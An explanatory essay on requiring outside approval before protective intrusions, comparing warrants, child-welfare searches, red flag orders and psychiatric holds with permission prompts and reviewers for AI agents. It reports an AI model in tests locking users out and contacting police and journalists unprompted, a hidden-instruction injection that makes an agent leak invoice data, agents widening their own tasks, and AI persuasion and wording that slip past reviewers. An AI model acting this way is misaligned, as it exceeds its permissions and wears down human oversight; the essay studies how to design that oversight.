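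Better-off parents tend to have more choice about whether to allow a search. Lawyers told the reporters that these parents often hire counsel immediately and refuse entry, after which the agency either goes to court or does without the search. Connecticut has tried to narrow the gap by telling parents their rights at the start. New York City opposed a similar rule in 2020, arguing that a formal warning would cause needless fear and make cases more adversarial. Connecticut's deputy commissioner said that families had given his staff more information since the change, and that the change had not harmed child safety. He was judging his own agency's policy, but his experience is some evidence against New York's prediction.

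*The Empty Promise of the Fourth Amendment in the Family Regulation System* (2023), a law review article, argues that even when caseworkers get an entry order from a family court, the order sometimes would not meet the requirements for a valid search warrant.

The suit that produced the 2023 figures challenges the pressure itself as unconstitutional (Molina, *Gould v. The City of New York*, 2025). In early 2026, a magistrate judge recommended letting the families sue as a class, subject to a district judge's review, according to *New York Families Win Class Certification in Fourth Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), an announcement by Paul, Weiss, one of the families' law firms.

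### The danger of waiting

The case for quick entry is serious. A small child cannot call for help, and a parent who expects a caseworker to return with an order has time to hide drugs or tell the child how to explain a bruise. New York law requires ACS to try to see the home after every report, so the agency says lawmakers, not caseworkers, made this choice. It also says that visits reveal hazards such as missing window guards and let it connect families with food pantries.

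ACS finds a danger that requires removing a child in fewer than 4 percent of its cases, or at most about 2,250 of the 56,400. Saving those children might justify searching many other homes, but it does not explain why a judge cannot approve the searches first. Ferguson's caseworkers had time to ask a judge, since about twelve hours passed between her refusal and their return.

A duty to respond to every report also lets other people decide whose home the agency enters. Max (2026), in *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports*, reports that Katie Valdez obtained an order of protection against her former partner in 2022. Valdez says that caseworkers then came repeatedly for more than a year, sometimes in the middle of the night, to question her children and check their bodies for signs of abuse. The former partner pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports.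 ACS says the law makes no exception for reports that may be fake. An AI that had to investigate every alert could be misused in the same way by a relative who disliked the new payee and kept reporting fraud.

Removing a child is a much graver act than searching a home, and New York law ordinarily requires a judge's approval unless there is no time to get it. *Archer v. City of New York* (2026), a class action that two families filed in May, alleges that the exception has become routine. According to the complaint, the city's Administration for Children's Services carries out about half of its removals without a court order, and took 1,397 children this way in 2025. In more than a quarter of such cases, the judge at the first hearing afterwards finds no legal ground for keeping the child in custody. At that rate, judges would have sent home about 350 of the children taken in 2025.

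These are the plaintiffs' claims, though they rely partly on ACS's own reports. A child's return does not prove that the removal was wrong, because a violent adult may have moved out in the meantime. The suit's other evidence is that removals fell sharply early in the pandemic without any increase in harm to children. Closed schools could have hidden some abuse from the teachers who usually report it, but the commissioner at the time told the city council that ACS had seen no sign of a large amount of undetected abuse.

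### Orders to give up guns

Judges have a more regular role in removing guns from people who seem dangerous. An extreme risk protection order, often called a red flag order, temporarily bars someone from having or buying guns, whether or not they have committed a crime. *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, published by Everytown, which campaigns for these laws, counts 22 states with such laws and at least 84,003 uses between 1999 and 2025.

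The applicant is usually a police officer, and a judge first decides most requests *ex parte*, without hearing from the gun owner. A full hearing follows, typically within 4 to 21 days, at which the gun owner can respond. The standard of proof varies by state and usually rises between the two decisions. In California, a police officer can get a temporary order at any hour by showing "reasonable cause" to believe that the person is dangerous, according to a table of state laws by the gun-safety group Giffords (2023). The final order requires clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter test. It lasts one to five years, according to Giffords (2025). California judges must also find that milder measures have failed or would not be enough.

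*Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,634 requests filed up to June 2020. The table shows how long a first order could last and how often judges granted each kind of order. Some states had no usable record of the requests for a first order that judges refused.

| State | First order lasts up to | First requests granted | Full hearings that ended in an order |
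|---|---|---|---|
| California | 21 days | No figure | 76% |
| Colorado | 14 days | 60% | 85% |
| Connecticut | 14 days | No figure | 51% |
| Florida | 14 days | 98% | 94% |
| Maryland | 7 days | 72% | 67% |
| Washington | 14 days | No figure | 88% |

In the three states with complete records, judges granted 89 percent of first requests. Across all six states, 78 percent of full hearings ended in an order, including orders the gun owner agreed to. Judges denied or dismissed about 16 percent. Most of the remaining outcomes were in Connecticut, where courts record a case as "other" if the owner hands the guns to someone else or agrees to their destruction. Connecticut's judges were therefore less skeptical than the state's 51 percent rate of orders suggests.

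Florida's judges approved nearly every request at both stages, while a third of Maryland's full hearings ended in a denial or dismissal. Part of this difference may be due to who applied. Only the police could apply in Florida, whereas family members and partners filed many of Maryland's requests. Zeoli and others studied 93 requests in Oregon and found that judges were more likely to grant those from the police than those from relatives or housemates. Police may choose stronger cases and write them up better, or judges may trust them more. Of the six states, only Colorado provided gun owners with a lawyer for the full hearing to help them test the evidence.

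The argument for a low first standard is that the order may save a life and is fairly easy to reverse. Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* that 13 to 23 orders prevent one suicide. In the earlier threshold formula, *p* × *a* is then between 1/23 and 1/13, or roughly 0.04 to 0.08. An order is worthwhile on average if a death is at least 23 times as bad as temporarily going without guns, and most people would probably say it is. But the estimate is uncertain. A study of one California county found no reduction in gun suicides. A Florida study found no clear change in them either, although gun homicides there rose less than expected.

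### Emergency psychiatric detention

In Florida, the need for prior approval does not depend on the seriousness of the intrusion, because taking away a gun requires it more often than locking someone in a hospital does. State law allows police officers and certain health professionals to send a person for an involuntary psychiatric examination. The *Baker Act Reporting Center Fiscal Year 2024-2025 Annual Report*, by Christy, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, counts 158,846 such examinations of 106,360 people. The police started 51 percent of them and health professionals 46 percent. Only 3 percent began with an *ex parte* court order, so about 154,000 began without a judge's approval.

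Virginia gives magistrates a larger part. Under *§ 37.2-809* of the Code of Virginia, a magistrate can order temporary detention of a person whose mental illness makes serious harm to themselves or others likely in the near future, including harm from an inability to meet basic needs. The person must also need treatment and be unwilling or unable to volunteer for it. For the emergency custody that often comes first, legislation from the Virginia General Assembly lets the magistrate consider hearsay, such as a relative's account of what a neighbor saw. The commitment hearing must take place within the 72-hour detention period, according to WYDaily (2023).

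Other states follow a similar pattern. According to the comparative review *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, emergency holds typically last 24 to 72 hours, and a probable-cause hearing on longer detention follows within five to seven days. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires clear and convincing evidence for commitment. The standard of proof is therefore lowest at the start, when the person has the least chance to contest the detention.

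It is hard to say how often these hearings overturn the original decision. The disAbility Law Center of Virginia's *Between Custody and Care* (2026) reports that no Virginia state agency collects data on the process or looks for patterns of concern. Data from one Boston court allow a rough comparison with a related procedure, the commitment of people with dangerous drug or alcohol use. *Use of Involuntary Emergency Treatment by Physicians and Law Enforcement* found that 170 of the 274 requests that doctors and police filed there in 2018, or 62 percent, led to commitment, so approval was not automatic.

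Judges may also base their decisions on things other than danger. *An Observational Study of Telemental Care Delivery*, on rural emergency departments, notes that some judges will commit a patient only if a psychiatric bed is free. It cites estimates of state commitment rates ranging from 0.23 to 43.8 per thousand people with serious mental illness. Differences in law and record-keeping must explain some of that 190-fold gap, but differences in danger are unlikely to explain the rest.

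### Blame for doing nothing

Officials who protect people have a reason to intrude that detectives usually lack. If a caseworker leaves a child at home and the child dies, the press will scrutinize the decision. If the caseworker removes a child who was safe, confidentiality rules keep most of the facts private, and the family may have little power to complain. *Archer* claims that rare, extreme cases "dominate media narratives and drive much of the decision making" in child protection, though the plaintiffs offer this as background and do not measure it.

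Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that acting in time prevents a loss of 50 and a wrongful intrusion causes a loss of 10. Acting is better for everyone concerned when

*p* × 50 > (1 − *p*) × 10

which means when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. Now suppose that the official takes the full blame for every harm that follows a failure to act, but answers for only one wrongful intrusion in ten. The 10 becomes 1, and the official is safer acting whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. The official doesn't have to be careless or cruel to intrude on this much weaker evidence. A judge who reviews the request faces similar blame for refusing it, so adding a reviewer does not necessarily restore the balance.

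A single death can also lead a state to change its rules. In November 2013 the time limit on holding Gus Deeds, the son of a Virginia state senator, ran out before anyone had found him a psychiatric bed. The next day he stabbed his father and killed himself. Virginia then required its state hospitals to admit people under detention orders when no private bed was available. WYDaily reports that state hospitals' admissions under these orders rose from 2,192 in 2015 to 6,649 in 2019, and from 8.8 to 23.9 percent of all admissions under the orders. These figures imply that total admissions grew by only about 12 percent, so the law seems mainly to have shifted patients to state hospitals rather than increased the number of people detained.

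One way to correct the imbalance is to hold officials accountable for wrongful intrusions. NYU Law's *Family Defense Clinic Files Landmark Class Action Over Unlawful Child Removals* reports that the federal appeals court covering New York has denied caseworkers immunity from damages when they bypass the court-order requirement. An AI's developer can do this during training by counting unnecessary intrusions as errors, including those that no client discovers.

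### When a later hearing helps

A prompt hearing can correct a mistake if the intrusion is still going on. The child can go home, the owner can get the guns back and the patient can leave the hospital. New York's first hearings and Maryland's gun hearings end a substantial share of emergency measures, although some of those measures were probably reasonable when they began. Speed matters because the harm continues until the decision. Ferguson's sons spent a month in foster care before the judge ruled.

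A home search, like reading private letters, is over before the family can contest it. Protective law therefore has good reason to accept weak evidence for a short, reversible measure, but much less reason to accept it for a search.

An AI could follow the same distinction. It might hold the client's payment on fairly weak evidence, provided the hold ended after three days unless a reviewer heard from her and found stronger evidence. Reading her messages would require the stronger evidence from the start.

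## Where must AI systems already ask, and do the people asked really check?

Police in the European Union need an outsider's approval before they use live facial recognition, which compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted or missing people. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using it in public places except for three purposes: to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety; and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Police must get approval for all three, including the first two, which are protective.

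### What Article 5 requires

The approval must come from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. Police must give reasons, and the authority may agree only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that the search is necessary, proportionate and strictly limited in time, place and the people sought. The authority must weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm that might follow without the system against how its use would affect everyone's rights. The threshold formula uses roughly the same quantities, although the Act puts no numbers on them.

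Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand and register the system in an EU database. They may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and a match alone cannot justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. That last rule matters because even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If a system searching for one missing child scans 200,000 people in a station in a day and wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will raise 20 false alarms.

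In urgent cases the police may start before getting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The Act's preamble limits this exception to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*). Even with the 24-hour deadline, a search for a missing child may be over before the authority rules on the request.

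The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of it, shows no change to these rules. The amendment added two bans to Article 5, one on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

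### Who gives the approval

Under Article 5, police may use live facial recognition only if their country has first passed a law with detailed rules. A country may set stricter rules than Article 5 does, or allow no use at all.

Police in the German state of Hesse have been testing live facial recognition with six cameras around Frankfurt's main station since July 2025. The technology helped Frankfurt police find a missing teenager in October 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Helps Rescue Missing Teen in Frankfurt* (2025). The state's interior ministry says AI video analysis in the city runs only with a judge's order, according to Particle News' *Frankfurt activates new police cameras on Zeil*. The civil-rights group GFF sued over the trial in April 2026, objecting that the cameras monitor countless people who are not suspects. A judge can limit whom the police look for, but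 the system has to scan the face of everyone who passes to find that person.

Other governments are also adopting live facial recognition. In July the German parliament voted to let the federal police use it when there is urgent danger to the state or an individual, though Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that too few members were present to make the vote final. In August, Gräsberg (2026) wrote in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* that police in Malmö, Sweden, would start using it that autumn. Italy had switched on its own system by October 1, according to McConvey's (2026) *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*.

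Italy's choice of reviewer is open to question. A parliamentary committee had proposed that police apply to a "magistrate", which in Italy can mean a judge or a prosecutor. Cimmarusti's *Real-time facial recognition* reports that the government's draft named the public prosecutor instead. According to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*, the final decree lets a prosecutor approve preventive use for up to fifteen days at a time, and a judge decides only when police are investigating a crime.

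Under *Coolidge*, American courts would probably reject the prosecutor as a reviewer, at least for that prosecutor's own investigations. The comparison is imperfect because Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from ministers. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the charges is not independent enough to approve police access to telephone records. That ruling did not concern the AI Act, and when the police are trying to prevent an attack, there may be no prosecution yet. Still, the same office could later prosecute the person the cameras identify.

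The draft that Cimmarusti describes also made a refusal less effective. Police who used recognition on stored images would have 24 hours to request approval. If the prosecutor refused, they would have to delete the results, unless the results were evidence of a crime. An officer who expected to find such evidence would lose little by searching first. Article 5 has no such exception for live searches.

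National authorities must report to the European Commission every year how many requests the reviewers decided and with what result. The Commission must publish combined figures, which will let readers calculate approval rates. But the Act does not explicitly require a count of requests that police changed or dropped after a warning, so the figures could omit as much as the FISC's older statistics did.

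Without prior approval, correction can be slow. Prague's airport began using live facial recognition in 2018. Travelers walked past the cameras for years, and the police switched the system off only after the Czech data protection authority confirmed that it broke the law, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia turns off Prague airport facial recognition system amid legal violations*.

### When a company reports its users

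Article 5 does not apply when a private company reads its users' conversations and reports one to the police. The company decides for itself whether to do this. American law generally stops communications providers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, but lets them tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company counts as such a provider.

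OpenAI's process became public because of a mass shooting. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

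O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to report it. According to the letter, they banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

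The reviewers did not all agree. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson recounts reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes about a dozen employees looking at the activity. Some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson's clients have an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but the company has confirmed part of the report. If the report is right, the people closest to the evidence had nobody outside the company they could take their disagreement to.

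### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some of the changes before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its criteria with outside experts several months earlier, because a person planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means or timing. Mental-health and behavioral experts now help the company assess difficult cases. She wrote that the revised criteria would have led OpenAI to report the account it banned in June.

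After meeting Canadian ministers in February, OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, regularly review the thresholds in its automated detection, and improve how it recognizes banned users who return. The killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only when the police released her name. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

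Even with these changes, the experts only advise and OpenAI decides, so the process fails the test that a reviewer have no stake in the answer. OpenAI's interests can favor either choice. Reporting users drives some of them away, while failing to report one who kills brings lawsuits and public anger. After Tumbler Ridge, the second risk must seem larger to OpenAI's staff than it did in June 2025.

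A warrant requirement would not have corrected this decision, because it can stop a company from reporting someone on weak evidence but cannot make the company apply for a warrant. To catch wrongful failures to report, a designer would need another mechanism, such as a right for any reviewer to send a case to an outside body, or an audit of cases the company chose not to report.

A looser threshold also has a drawback, and its size depends on how rare real attackers are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The automated system flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. Strict reviewers report 60 percent of the real cases they see and 1 percent of the false ones. More flexible reviewers report 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones.

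| Threshold | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 54 | 500 | 10% |
| Flexible | 81 | 2,500 | 3% |

The flexible threshold leads to reports on 27 more planners and 2,000 more people who were planning nothing. Many people would accept that tradeoff if each report led to a careful phone call. It is harder to accept if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis, as they did at William Case's. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting", and the most useful information would be how many people OpenAI reports and what the police find.

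### When the model wants to act

In these cases a classifier flags a conversation and employees decide what to do. A capable agent with access to email could also contact the police itself. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and law enforcement. It did this when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer and an instruction to act boldly.

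Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the version published in January 2026, the company accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once Claude has exhausted other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to basically rule this out because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has not set up support for AI systems that report people on their own initiative. Claude may instead raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. When someone's life is at risk, it should always at least direct the user to emergency services.

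OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models not to adopt goals beyond their instructions and listed whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples of what to avoid. In October 2026, "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. The word "ordinarily" leaves more to the model's judgment than a list of forbidden goals, but secretly calling the police still fits poorly with both faithfulness to human intent and human oversight.

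A model that followed either document could tell the elderly client that the payments look like fraud and refuse to send the next one. It would need permission before contacting anyone else. That is a form of asking first, but it would be asking the client and the company that runs the service, and neither is independent. The companies can also rewrite these documents whenever they like.

Anthropic's third reason resembles Justice Alito's point about health checks, that there may be nobody to ask. If there were an outside body that could take a report from an AI, examine it and decide whether to act, the case for forbidding such reports would be weaker. Doubts about Claude's judgment would also matter less, since Claude would only be applying to the body that makes the decision.

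### Asking the user

In everyday use, the person who approves an AI agent's actions is usually its user. The agent stops and shows a permission prompt, a message asking the user to allow an action such as deleting a file or sending an email. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 show such prompts while they work. They argue that people must stay involved because only users know what they want, and because an attacker who can trick an agent may also be able to trick a second model that checks it. But they also describe users as "OK-button machines". A single programming task can produce dozens of prompts, and a developer who reads each one will get little else done.

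Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Utah's judges approve the same share of warrant applications on first submission. As with the warrants, the rate doesn't show how carefully people check, since most of the actions are probably fine. In February 2026, Anthropic had reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

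Partly because of the 93 percent figure, Anthropic built a mode in which another model reviews actions in the user's place. In the company's tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 17 percent figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases.

### Rules that people write for themselves

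Perhaps people would make better decisions in advance, before they tired of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and the return home. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those requests, for example by reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

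One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
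| The user, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, users had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran automatically.

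Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who wrote "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so those who got one were more permissive. Of those 23 people, 17 (74 percent) let the assistant read the messages, compared with 35 percent of the group asked to approve everything. Among all 35 people with rules, including the two who had chosen "allow", the assistant read the messages in 19 cases (54 percent), so the gap is smaller but remains. Yan attributes the gap to people stating a preference without committing themselves to it. Writing a rule may also make people feel protected already, although the experiment did not test that.

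The comparison has other weaknesses. Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules, so the assignment was not fully random. The difference between that group and the model-reviewed group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The money and messages were imaginary, and people who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each prompt. They might have taken longer if the prompts had involved their own bank account.

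An overreaching action also isn't necessarily harmful. All 31 people with rules who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and it is hard to say they were wrong. Users have the right to extend the task, as they do when they agree to $12 of travel insurance. The experiment is better evidence that prompts let an agent widen its own job than that they let it do damage.

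The results from the model-reviewed group may be more useful to a designer. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the users, along with three that the task required, and the users approved 46 percent of the overreaching ones. If the model had been able to refuse actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three of the eleven actions people needed, so leaving the decision to users kept the assistant useful.

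A firm rule depends on software that recognizes the actions it covers. Yan built a system that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The system missed 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. A client could forbid her AI to send out private information, and one of its tools could still do so because the system had put it in the wrong category.

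### Screens that show the consequences

Some bad requests look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

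In the study, published in November, 80 volunteers each decided 12 such requests, half of which broke the user's stated limits. The volunteers used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth combined the facts in the log into one sentence about the result, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and was about to send it to the auditor.

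| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, results were 7.9 points better than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either screen.

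The best screen raised the share of bad requests refused (*s* in the earlier formula) from 45 to 76 percent and the share of good requests refused (*f*) from 8 to 14 percent. If those rates held for 10,000 requests, 100 of them bad, people using the best screen would refuse 31 more bad requests and about 580 more good ones, and would spend an extra 47 hours deciding. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action. It would make sense before an agent discloses someone's private messages, but not before it renames a file.

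Real users would probably miss more bad requests than these volunteers did. Half the requests in the study were bad, and bad requests are easier to miss when they are rare. The volunteers also knew their whole task was to review requests, whereas a user at home wants the agent to finish the job.

The sentence about the consequence is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from, using a record that the agent cannot alter. In tests without human reviewers, it detected 89 percent of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43 to 5 percent. An outside reviewer of a protective AI could use the same kind of record to check the application about the elderly client against what the system actually did, instead of relying on the system's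 own account.

### Legal duties for the AI itself

All these arrangements put the duty to ask, or to refuse, on a person or a company. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that the law should place some duties directly on AI agents. Developers would have to design agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for order them to.

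O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI agents that are loyal only to their user. A corrupt official today needs other people to carry out illegal orders, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk. Loyal AI agents would do none of these things. Punishing the user afterwards may not be enough, for much the same reasons that damages do not deter unlawful searches very well. O'Keefe and colleagues compare imposing legal duties on AI agents to the way the law already imposes them on corporations, which are not human either, and an agent could have duties without rights.

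The proposal relies on design more than punishment, which addresses the objection that an AI has no money to pay and does not fear prison. A government agency could not use an AI agent until the developer had shown that the agent follows the law. An outsider could check this by giving the agent planted orders, some legal and some illegal, much like the planted requests used to test reviewers.

If the Fourth Amendment's limits applied to a police department's AI agent as they do to an officer, the agent would refuse to go through a suspect's email until a judge had issued a warrant. The company's AI in the example would have no such duty even if it followed the law, because the Amendment does not bind private companies.

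An AI agent that plans arrests also has to decide what the law is. Under ICE's 2025 memo on home entries, such an agent could have followed the department's lawyers and sent the officers in. An agent that tried to predict what a court would hold might have refused, but it would have been overruling its own agency on a question the Supreme Court had not settled. Someone has to choose between these designs before the agency starts using the agent. If the agency chooses, it will probably prefer the design that accepts its own lawyers' advice.

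## What changes when the applicant is an AI?

A police officer applies for one search at a time, after hours of work, and may have to answer a magistrate's questions in person. An AI can apply thousands of times a day, argues unusually well, and can often achieve the same result in a way that nobody thought to forbid. These differences raise doubts about whether reviewers can handle the volume of requests and resist persuasion, whether rules can list every act that needs approval, and how much power many separate approvals add up to.

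### Ten thousand requests a day

If a company has 100,000 clients and its AI makes one request about each of them every ten days, its reviewers will receive 10,000 requests a day. Utah's courts together received about 42 electronic warrant applications a day in January 2020, the busiest period that *Unwarranted Warrants* covers.

The table shows how many people would have to be on duty, each reviewing for eight hours without a break.

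| Minutes per request | What took about this long in Utah | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The median review | 63 |
| 7 | The median refusal | 146 |
| 9 | The average review, without extreme outliers | 188 |
| 12 | The average review, according to the judiciary | 250 |

Utah's judges took more than twice as long over a typical refusal as over a typical approval, and a quarter of refusals took about 12 minutes or more. A company that hired 63 reviewers would give them enough time to approve a typical request but not enough to refuse one. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, 63 reviewers would cost about $110 per client a year, and 250 would cost about $438.

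The number of requests may also grow, because applying takes an AI almost no time or effort. Utah's police filed about 27 applications a day in 2017, and the researchers suspect that the number later rose partly because the electronic system made applying quicker and easier.

Hiring more reviewers does not stop them from getting used to the work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. The researchers could not rule out that the agents had improved. But better code would not obviously explain why reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls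 this kind of decline in scrutiny "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

Asking for authorization less often may make review more effective. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action than when it saw only a selection, because the simulated reviewer got tired. The model assumes fatigue, so it shows how extra review can backfire, but not how quickly real reviewers tire.

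An AI could ask less often if reviewers approved rules instead of single acts. The surveillance court already does this for Section 702, the large program that collects foreigners' communications. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, an intelligence analyst then decides, from facts about each person, whether that person is a reasonable source of foreign intelligence. The drawback is that no judge considers any individual target. That may be acceptable for one-day holds on payments, but not for reading private messages.

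Software could also sort the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests are unjustified, and the software forwards 1,000 requests, including 160 of the unjustified ones. Twenty-five reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each. If they refuse 90 percent of the unjustified requests they see, they stop 144. If 63 hurried reviewers read everything and refuse 45 percent of the unjustified requests, they stop 90. Sorting also raises unjustified requests from 2 percent to 16 percent of what reviewers see, which helps because people are better at finding what they see often.

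However, the software approves the other 40 bad requests without any person seeing them, and an AI that learns which wording the software treats as routine could increase that number. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the requests the software approved. Checking one in 100 would take about two more reviewers and would find one of the bad requests every two or three days.

### The only account the reviewer reads

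Because the reviewer usually hears only from the applicant, a persuasive applicant has a large advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), either an AI or a human tried to change people's minds about British policies in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more.

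The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words, while theirs averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

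A trained reviewer applying a legal standard might be harder to sway than a volunteer chatting about policy. But Utah's judges spent hardly any more time on long affidavits than on short ones, so adding claims to an application may reduce the scrutiny each claim gets. A cap on length would help, and the application to read the elderly client's messages would fit within 300 words. But the facts against the request need their own space, or the AI could use the cap as a reason to leave out the grandson.

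A stronger remedy is to have an opponent argue the other side. In the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers had about half of them start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After two AIs argued opposite sides, the share of correct answers rose from 41 to 58 percent. When people heard only one AI, as a magistrate ordinarily hears only one side, accuracy did not improve (51 percent before and 49 percent after).

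An opponent therefore helps, but people who heard both sides still got only 58 percent of the answers right. Panels of judges with weighted votes did better, with accuracy rising from 46 to 65 percent, although a panel of three would need three times as many reviewers as a single judge.

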